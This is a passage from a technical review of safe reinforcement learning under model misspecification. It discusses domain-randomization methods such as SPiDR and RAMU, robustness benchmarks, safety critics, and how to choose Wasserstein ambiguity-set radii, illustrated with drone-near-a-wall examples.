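It is harder to show that λ*v* is large enough. The proof assumes that, for every state and action, the real next-state distribution is close in KL divergence to the average of the simulators' distributions. This rules out any real outcome that none of the simulators can produce.

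The simulators' predictions must also differ by some minimum amount everywhere. Suppose the simulators vary the motor strength but leave out the wind. A hovering drone stays in the same place in all of them, so *v* is zero and there is no penalty, although a real breeze would push it 5 cm a second. RAMU also failed to account for this breeze. As and colleagues consider the assumption that predictions differ mild, because many real systems have process and sensor noise. But *v* is calculated from simulated next states, so the simulators need to include that noise.

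The bound on the gap also includes a term that accounts for the limited number of simulators. With eight simulators and the constants in the proof, this term alone is larger than the greatest possible distance between two states. The evidence that SPiDR works well with eight simulators therefore comes from experiments rather than the proof.

### Six simulated tasks and two real robots

The simulated tasks included walking, balancing a pole, steering around hazards and driving a race car. Each test changed something that training had held fixed, such as the length of the pole. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, while standard training and plain randomization did not. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks with walking robots and poles, but only SPiDR met the limit with the race car.

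On average, the penalty was large enough to cover the difference between the training and test costs in all six tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid. In the three tasks where the number of simulators was varied, eight or more were enough to meet the limit. Using up to 32 added little to the training time. Training a version that balanced the pole using camera images took 33 minutes with the penalty and 30 without it, which supports the practitioners' claim that randomization scales.

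One of the real robots was a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow walking commands while keeping its joints away from the ends of their range. Policies had five trials each on the car and ten each on the Go1. SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Plain randomization met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the more aggressive randomized policy often overshot the goal.

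RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it had trained in a single simulator. Plain randomization lost about as much reward as SPiDR when moved to the real Go1, so it seems that randomization kept the robot walking and the penalty kept its joints within their limits. A version of RAMU with randomization might have done much better.

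A simpler precaution is to train with a lower cost limit. On the real car, this reduced the cost but not by enough, even when the researchers set the limit to zero in simulation. The algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero limit.

### Disturbing a frozen policy

The simulated tests of SPiDR changed physical properties or added missing physics, so they reveal little about noise with the wrong distribution. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests random noise directly. This benchmark trains policies with 17 robust and six standard algorithms, usually on an undisturbed task, then freezes the policies and adds disturbances. One set of tests uses a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The table shows the best-performing method among those that learn by interacting with a simulator.

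| What the test disturbs | Examples | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random sensor noise; errors chosen to mislead the policy | ATLA-SA |
| Actions | Random noise; a constant offset; a push against the chosen action | ATLA-SA |
| Dynamics | Motors at 80% strength; motors that fade or fluctuate; 60 N pushes; random noise in the state | Domain randomization |
| Timing of actions | A delay of 8 ms, fixed or random | Domain randomization |

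Domain randomization trained with gravity, body and motor strength within 10% of their normal values, so motors at 80% strength were outside its training range. ATLA-SA trains against an opponent that corrupts the policy's observations, yet it also did best when the actions were noisy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is designed for does not reliably predict its strengths. ATLA-SA also had a memory of the last 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, versus 1 million for domain randomization, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the opponent.

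In a larger set of 220 conditions, mostly changes to gravity, body and motor strength, the robust methods scored on average 10.3 points more than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points more under the most severe. The scale sets 0 and 100 at fixed reference scores for each task. It measures how well the policy does its task, not how often it breaks a safety limit.

The benchmark tests RAMU and SPiDR only on two other simulated tasks, a walking humanoid and a robot arm opening a drawer. SPiDR gave the most consistent balance of performance and safety. When friction, mass, damping or delays were outside the training ranges, SPiDR opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes and kept its joint-limit cost within budget in 84%. Plain randomization opened the drawer just as often but never stayed within budget.

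The 0% result is weak evidence about randomization, because that version had no cost limit during training. The comparison between RAMU and SPiDR is also uneven, since SPiDR trained with randomization and RAMU did not. On the humanoid, SPiDR had the highest reward and survival rate when the test delayed actions by 20 to 80 ms. However, Chen and colleagues list training ranges for this task that include delays of 20 to 60 ms, so training covered much of the test range.

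### Judging the state or the action

Researchers can also train a safety filter in randomized simulators. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes two ways to do this for a four-legged robot. Both use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability that the robot will not fall within a set number of future steps.

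A state-only critic takes only the robot's state as input, so the filter has to predict where an action will lead before evaluating it. Ju and colleagues use the standard simulator for this prediction, so the filter may change the action in the wrong direction if the robot behaves differently from the simulator. A state-action critic also takes the proposed action as input and learns its effect from the randomized simulators, so the filter needs no separate prediction. Ju and colleagues report that the state-action critic handles changed conditions better. Both critics still learn from falls in the training simulators, so either could underestimate the risk of falling if the real noise is stronger than in training.

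The filter trains several critics and averages the most pessimistic estimates. Disagreement between the critics therefore makes the robot seem less safe, but it also weakens the filter's response. The size of each correction is proportional to

1 / (‖*a*‖² + σ²/λₛ)

where *a* is here the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, σ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and λₛ is a constant. If ‖*a*‖ is 1, a disagreement large enough to make σ²/λₛ equal to 1 halves the correction. SPiDR does the opposite, because its penalty always grows with disagreement.

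The researchers trained the robot on flat ground and tested it with action noise and sudden pushes, on both flat and uneven ground. With randomization alone, its success rate fell sharply even when action noise was infrequent. Adding their filter gave the highest success rates, and its advantage was largest when the noise was moderate or frequent. The filter worked better looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead than 50, which made it too cautious. Ju and colleagues describe the action noise as a stand-in for a poor policy. The filter can correct this noise if it enters before the filter, but it could not correct noise from a faulty motor.

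### Tests that retrain at each noise level

Each of these tests changes the conditions after training. An experiment that retrains the agent at every noise level can produce a similar-looking graph, but it doesn't test misspecification. In the earlier margin example, gusts 1.5 times as strong as assumed raised the probability of a breach from 0.1% to 2% per second. If the designer instead measures the new gusts and widens the margin from 31 cm to 46 cm, the probability stays at 0.1%, which shows only that the method can handle stronger wind when the wind's strength is known.

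Counts of falls during training have the same limitation. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region, and corrects the learning update for the steps that controller took. Compared with standard training, this reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots. The reduction is useful for anyone who has to train on real hardware, but the researchers counted falls in the same environment where the agent was learning. Repeating the training with more noise would show how much harder the task becomes, because the agent would learn from the new noise each time.

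The recovery controller is an exception, since Daneshmand and colleagues prepare it in advance and keep it fixed while the agent learns. If the noise changed and they did not rebuild the controller, the experiment would test misspecification in that part of the system. Similarly, only the cautious prior faced a mismatch in Wendl and colleagues' actuator-noise experiment.

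## How large the set of distributions should be, and what the caution costs

A distributionally robust guarantee depends on the radius of its ambiguity set, which somebody has to choose. Sceptics object that the set therefore only replaces an unchecked distribution with an unchecked radius. Research on sampling-based planners, which find a route by growing a tree of randomly chosen movements, gives this objection some support. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) write that, as far as they know, all earlier planners of this type that use Wasserstein sets treat the radius as a tuning parameter.

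The objection is slightly overstated, because a radius of zero is the original assumption, and any larger radius covers other winds as well as the assumed one, provided the drone can still find an acceptable action. But the proof covers the true wind only if its distribution is in the set, so the designer needs some reason to believe it is.

### Setting a radius from recorded gusts

If the recorded gusts serve as the nominal distribution, the radius should be at least the distance between the recording and the true distribution. In one dimension, that distance comes mostly from chance, because some pushes appear more or less often in the recording than in the true distribution. For Gaussian pushes with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the Wasserstein-1 distance between *n* independent recorded pushes and the true distribution averages about 13/√*n* cm. Reducing the average distance to 2 mm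 therefore takes about 4,100 gusts, and reducing it to 1 mm takes four times as many.

In more than two dimensions, the gaps between recorded disturbances matter more. If the possible disturbances fill a cube divided into cells a tenth as wide as the cube, there are 10 cells in one dimension, 1,000 in three and a million in six. With only 10,000 recordings, almost all the cells in six dimensions are empty, so most of the true distribution's probability has to move to another cell to reach a recording. The error shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −1/*d*, where *n* is the number of recordings and *d* is the number of dimensions, so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as much data.

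Wind can push a drone along three axes and twist it around each of them, so the disturbance has six dimensions, and halving the error takes about 64 times the data. Recording ten-second stretches of wind instead of single gusts would capture persistence, but it would also add dimensions. Even if the wind pushes in only one direction, each stretch has ten dimensions, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data.

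In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate a radius with a stated confidence. Their method uses a first batch of recordings to draw a box around the disturbances and divides the box into cells. It then counts how many recordings from a second batch fall into each cell and calculates a range for each cell's true probability. If there are 150 cells and 100 of 10,000 recordings fall into one of them, that cell's range is about 0.65% to 1.5%, given a requirement of 99% confidence that all 150 ranges contain the true probabilities. The radius is the largest distance between the counted distribution and any distribution that fits all these ranges.

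The method also allows for the probability in each cell lying as far from the cell's centre as possible. In one dimension, a radius of 2 mm therefore requires cells less than 4 mm wide, so more than 150 cells if the recorded pushes span 60 cm. In six dimensions, even halving each range produces 64 cells. The guarantee for the set covers only disturbances inside the box, so the planner has to allow separately for the chance of a stronger one.

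Gracia and colleagues need less data because they learn several low-dimensional sets instead of one high-dimensional set. If a designer splits six dimensions into two groups of three, halving the error takes about 8 times the data instead of 64. The separate sets don't capture how the two groups vary together, so the planner has to allow for more combinations, but they report that the smaller radii make their planner less cautious overall. Both planners assume that disturbances are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

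A set of next-state distributions needs even more data than a set of noise distributions, because it needs data for each state and action, whereas every recorded gust helps to estimate a single noise distribution. Zhou and colleagues analyse learning the transitions from one long run in which the agent chooses its actions at random, without regard to its state. A drone cannot safely act at random beside a wall, so it would have to collect this data in a simulator.

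### When only the expected cost matters

Zhou and colleagues reply that a designer who cares about expected cost may not need this many samples. The Wasserstein distance limits the error in the expected value of every function with a limited slope, but the designer needs that limit only for the value function. The average of 10,000 independent measurements of a single quantity has an error of about a hundredth of that quantity's standard deviation, whatever the number of dimensions.

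They therefore also bound the loss from a wrong model using only the error in the expected value function, which can give a much smaller bound than the Wasserstein distance. The error has to be small for all states and actions at once, which requires additional regularity conditions. Under these conditions, and for discounted costs, they obtain a rate of 1/√*n* when the noise is learned from *n* samples. Halving the error then takes four times the data, even in six dimensions. With 10,000 samples and ignoring constants, 1/√*n* is 0.01, while *n* to the power −1/6 is 0.22.

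This reply works well for a CMDP with a smooth cost, but less well for a hard limit, because the value function jumps where the drone touches the wall. It also describes the loss from trusting a single estimated model, so it does not show that a small ambiguity set contains the true distribution. Covering the error in expected cost may take a smaller radius than containing the true wind distribution, but the guarantee then applies only to expected cost.

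### Tomorrow's wind

These rates apply only to the wind conditions in which the recordings were made. Even from a million gusts recorded in June, we can't tell whether July will be calm or stormy.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, separate the two problems in one formula. Their method learns a probability distribution over controllers and draws one of them at random. With probability at least 1 − α over the recorded data,

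worst-case expected loss ≤ average recorded loss + *L*ρ + √(2σ²(*D* + ln(*n*/α))/(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of recorded wind trajectories and ρ is the largest permitted shift between the training wind and the deployment wind. *L* measures how sensitive the loss is to the wind, σ measures how much the loss varies, and *D* is the KL divergence between the learned distribution over controllers and one chosen before seeing the data.

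Suppose σ = 1, *D* = 5 and α = 0.01. The last term is 0.54 with 100 trajectories and 0.06 with 10,000. If *L* is 9 per metre and ρ is 5 cm, the shift term *L*ρ is 0.45 in both cases. Each trajectory counts as one point, so a new breeze of only 5 mm a second for 100 seconds is a shift of 5 cm. More data cannot reduce the shift term. The designer can reduce it by choosing a controller less sensitive to the wind, but still has to supply ρ.

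A designer could estimate ρ from past changes. Given 19 measured changes in the wind between consecutive recording sessions, the next change has at most a 5% chance of being larger than all of them, provided that the changes are exchangeable. This still requires an assumption, now about changes in the wind instead of gusts, and the designer has far fewer changes than gusts to learn from.

Another option is to keep updating the set. Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, build it from the most recent disturbances because the noise may drift. Using fewer recordings keeps the data recent but increases the sampling error. Suppose the average push on the drone changes by 1 cm every 100 seconds. The best compromise is to use about the last two minutes of data, which gives a combined error of about 18 mm from sampling and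 drift. With the earlier limit of 0.1% per second, a Wasserstein-1 radius of 18 mm would require a margin of about 18 m. Chen and Doerschel also assume that disturbances are independent and identically distributed with mean zero over the controller's planning period, so the noise must drift little within that period.

### A radius from the controller instead of from data

Sampling the drone's position is also useless for setting a radius. The position's distribution changes from moment to moment, and Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* that a controller sees exactly one sample from it at each moment.

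*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) derives the radius of the set from the controller. It adds a fast correction to an ordinary controller to keep the true system close to the designer's model. The controller repeatedly predicts the state from the known model and compares the prediction with the measured state. From the difference, it estimates an unknown force acting on the system, smooths the estimate with a filter and subtracts the result from its next command.

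Suppose an unexpected wind accelerates the drone at 0.5 m/s², and the controller estimates the acceleration correctly at once. With a filter setting of 50 per second, the correction cancels 63% of the wind after 20 milliseconds and 99% after 100 milliseconds, by which time the drone has gained about 1 cm/s. The controller cannot cancel truly random gusts, because they end before it can respond. But if it can limit the effect of everything the model leaves out, the distance between the true and modelled state distributions has a fixed limit, which is the radius of the set and can be calculated without samples.

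The calculation replaces the unverified radius with other assumptions. Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues assume that the designer knows how quickly the unknown forces can change with the state and how large they can grow. They also assume that the known part of the dynamics is linear and that the randomness comes from Brownian motion, which has Gaussian steps and no sudden jumps. The unknown forces must also act through the same channels as the controls. A typical quadrotor has to tilt before it can resist a sideways gust, so the theory would not cover such a gust unless the designer used a simplified model in which the drone can accelerate directly in any direction.

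These assumptions may be easier to defend than a radius. An engineer can often estimate from physics how quickly drag grows with speed, and the limit remains valid if the wind changes within the stated bounds. But the guarantee no longer holds in a storm that exceeds those bounds, and recordings from calmer weather cannot rule out such a storm.

### What the tests of the adaptive controller show

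*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines this controller with a planner that must also avoid moving obstacles. The planner's radius is the sum of a radius for the robot, which comes from the adaptive controller, and a radius for the obstacles, which comes from samples. The old sampling problem therefore remains for the obstacles. In the paper's formula, the obstacle radius also appears to shrink too fast as samples accumulate, because the exponent matches the standard bound for a power of the distance rather than for the distance itself.

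They simulated a robot moving in two dimensions with errors in its assumed dynamics, and limited the planner to a 5% probability of collision at each planning step. The table compares the planner with and without the adaptive correction, over 100 runs on each route. A failure is a collision, a planning problem with no solution or a numerical breakdown. The last column compares the tracking cost of successful runs with that of the ordinary controller in a system without modelling errors.

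| Route | Radius | Failures without correction | Failures with correction | Extra tracking cost with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0.04 | 24% | 0% | 9% |
| Circle | 0.02 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Lissajous curve | 0.04 | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| Spiral | 0.04 | 44% | 1% | 10% |

The correction helped. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. But both versions used the same radius, so the comparison shows the value of the adaptive controller, not of the ambiguity set. The planner also estimated the worst 5% of outcomes from 40 samples, so each estimate depended mainly on two of them.

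Hakobyan and colleagues started with the radii certified by the theory, then tuned them to balance caution against performance. The table lists the tuned radii, which the theory does not certify, so the results do not show whether the robot could have completed its routes with a certified radius.

### One unknown wind or a new one every second

Even the right radius can produce too much caution if the opponent may choose a new distribution at every step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) design controllers against such an opponent in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*. They say this describes a disturbance whose distribution changes within the set, and concede that it is conservative when the distribution is fixed but unknown.

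Suppose a drone has to fly through ten gaps. A breeze from the left has a 1% chance of causing a crash at each of five gaps, and a breeze from the right has the same chance at each of the other five. If the breeze keeps one direction throughout the flight, the probability of a crash is 4.9% in either case. An opponent who can reverse the breeze between gaps raises this to 9.6%. With a limit of 5%, the robust method would reject the flight even though it is acceptable in a steady breeze from either side. With four possible winds, each dangerous in a different quarter of the gaps, the opponent could make the risk almost four times as high as it is in a steady wind.

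Designers accept this drawback of rectangularity because rectangularity lets them work backwards from the last gap. If the wind is fixed, the wind chosen at the first gap also applies at the last, so the gaps can't be solved one at a time. Two candidate winds would be easy to check separately, but a Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many. Chen, Li and colleagues explain that a fixed opponent would turn the step-by-step problem into a single problem with very many variables, which they consider intractable.

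Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning during the flight. If the breeze is a steady 5 cm a second from one side and independent gusts have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average of 16 pushes identifies the breeze's direction correctly about 98% of the time, so the drone could correct for it. This information is useless to a planner designed for a new distribution every second, because the next wind can be anything in the set whatever the previous 16 pushes were.

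For a drone in turbulent air, the changing opponent may still be the better model. Limiting how fast the wind can change, as SPACE2TIME does, is a possible compromise, but the designer then has to justify that limit as well.

### Disturbances that respond to the policy

A set of distributions that is too cautious for a steady wind can be too small when the disturbance comes from other people. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it, while hesitation may encourage others to speed up and close the gap. They call fixed ambiguity sets "fundamentally inadequate" for disturbances like these, which depend on the policy.

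Suppose a cautious car records 1,000 merges in which other drivers give way 95% of the time. The sampling error is less than one percentage point, so a designer might consider a total variation radius of 0.05 sufficient, since it allows for drivers giving way as little as 90% of the time. The designer then trains a more assertive policy against the distributions within that radius. If drivers give way to the new policy only 70% of the time, the true distribution is far outside the set, and recording more merges by the cautious car would not have revealed this.

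"Fundamentally inadequate" seems too strong. The opponent in a rectangular set can already react to the current state and action, so a set with a radius of 0.25 would have included these drivers. But nothing in the data from the old policy indicates that the radius should be so large, and a radius of 0.25 everywhere would probably make the car too cautious to merge.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh replace the set of distributions with a second agent whose actions, along with the car's, affect the next state. The car maximises its worst-case reward over this agent's behaviour and must keep its worst-case safety score above a limit. The car learns the dynamics from experience, and the algorithm chooses both agents' policies in each training episode. This can be done in a simulator but not on real roads, where the algorithm can't control how other drivers behave.

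The average shortfall in reward and the average safety violation per episode both provably approach zero as training continues. The bound on the reward shortfall contains a factor *C*ᴴ, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. *C* is at least 2 if the dynamics can preserve the distance between two states, so for 20 steps this factor is at least a million. The proof assumes that the remaining noise is independent, identically distributed and sub-Gaussian. Modelling the other drivers explicitly therefore leaves less of the car's behaviour to the noise model, but the proof still depends on that model.

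### What a larger radius costs

The example of the drone with a safety filter shows how caution grows with the radius. As before, the drone is 1 m from the wall, must stay more than 0.5 m away after its next move with 99% probability, and has a Gaussian estimate of the wind with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The last two columns show how often the drone would end up within 0.5 m of the wall if it used the whole permitted move.

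| Wasserstein-1 radius | Margin | Furthest permitted move towards the wall | Breaches in the estimated wind | Breaches in a wind 1.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 m | 0.27 m | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5 mm | 0.31 m | 0.19 m | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| 1 mm | 0.37 m | 0.13 m | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 2 mm | 0.47 m | 0.03 m | 0.0002% | 0.09% |
| 5 mm | 0.77 m | None: it must retreat 0.27 m | Almost never | Almost never |
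| 10 mm | 1.27 m | None: it must retreat 0.77 m | – | – |

If the motors can move the drone at most 0.5 m in a second, the filter has no acceptable action once the radius exceeds 7.3 mm. With fewer than about 310 recorded gusts, the average sampling error alone is larger than that. A designer with little data may therefore have to choose between a radius too small to cover the sampling error and one so large that the filter rejects every action.

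The table also supports tuning the radius, because it shows that a set can protect the drone from many distributions it does not contain. The stronger wind is 40 mm from the estimate, far outside every set in the table, yet a radius of 1 mm is enough to keep breaches below 1%. This is because the opponent in the set uses all of its allowed distance on the most harmful gusts, whereas most of the stronger wind's distance comes from pushes that do no harm. But a designer who tunes the radius against one kind of wind learns little about whether it will protect against another. With a radius of 1 mm, a wind that pushes the drone 40 cm towards the wall in 2% of seconds would make it break the limit twice as often as permitted.

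The tests of LUCID and RAMU described earlier show the same trade-off. Doubling LUCID's calibrated limit made its filter raise false alarms in most safe states, and larger changes to the next states made RAMU's policies safer but reduced their reward. Hakobyan and colleagues report only one radius for each route, so their results cannot show which radius gives the best balance.

A designer also can't copy a radius from one paper to another without checking how the paper measures distance. The method of Hakobyan and colleagues uses Wasserstein distances of order 2 or higher, which penalise long moves more heavily than Wasserstein-1 does. In calm air, with a 0.1% limit, a radius of 2 mm requires a margin of 6.3 cm under order 2 and 2 m under Wasserstein-1. The order-2 set is less cautious because it excludes more winds. To include a wind that pushes the drone 2 m once in a thousand seconds,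 it would need a radius of 6.3 cm, which would raise the margin to 2 m.

A less sensitive controller can reduce the penalty for a given radius. In Herceg and Antunes's formula, the penalty for a shift is the radius times the controller's sensitivity. Suppose one controller has an average loss of 10 and a sensitivity of 9 per metre, while another has an average loss of 10.3 and a sensitivity of 2 per metre. Leaving aside the sampling term, the first is better for shifts of up to 4.3 cm and the second for larger ones. The second controller's average loss is 0.3 higher when the wind has not changed, but each extra centimetre of radius adds only 0.02 to its bound, compared with 0.09 for the first.

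Chen and Doerschel's planner decides separately how each future command should respond to each earlier disturbance, whereas many planners fix in advance how strongly the controller will respond to errors. This flexibility increases the number of starting states from which a plan exists. They report that in simulations their planner also performed better on average than one with a fixed response. It needs more computation, because a ten-step plan with one control and one disturbance has 45 responses to choose and a 25-step plan has 300.

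Even with this flexibility, a plan may not exist for every radius. In Hakobyan and colleagues' method, the guarantee lapses whenever the planner finds no solution, and they leave a fallback for future work. Chen and Doerschel prove that if their planner has a solution at the start, it will continue to have one. Their proof assumes a known bound on the disturbance, so the designer again has to know how strong the wind can get.
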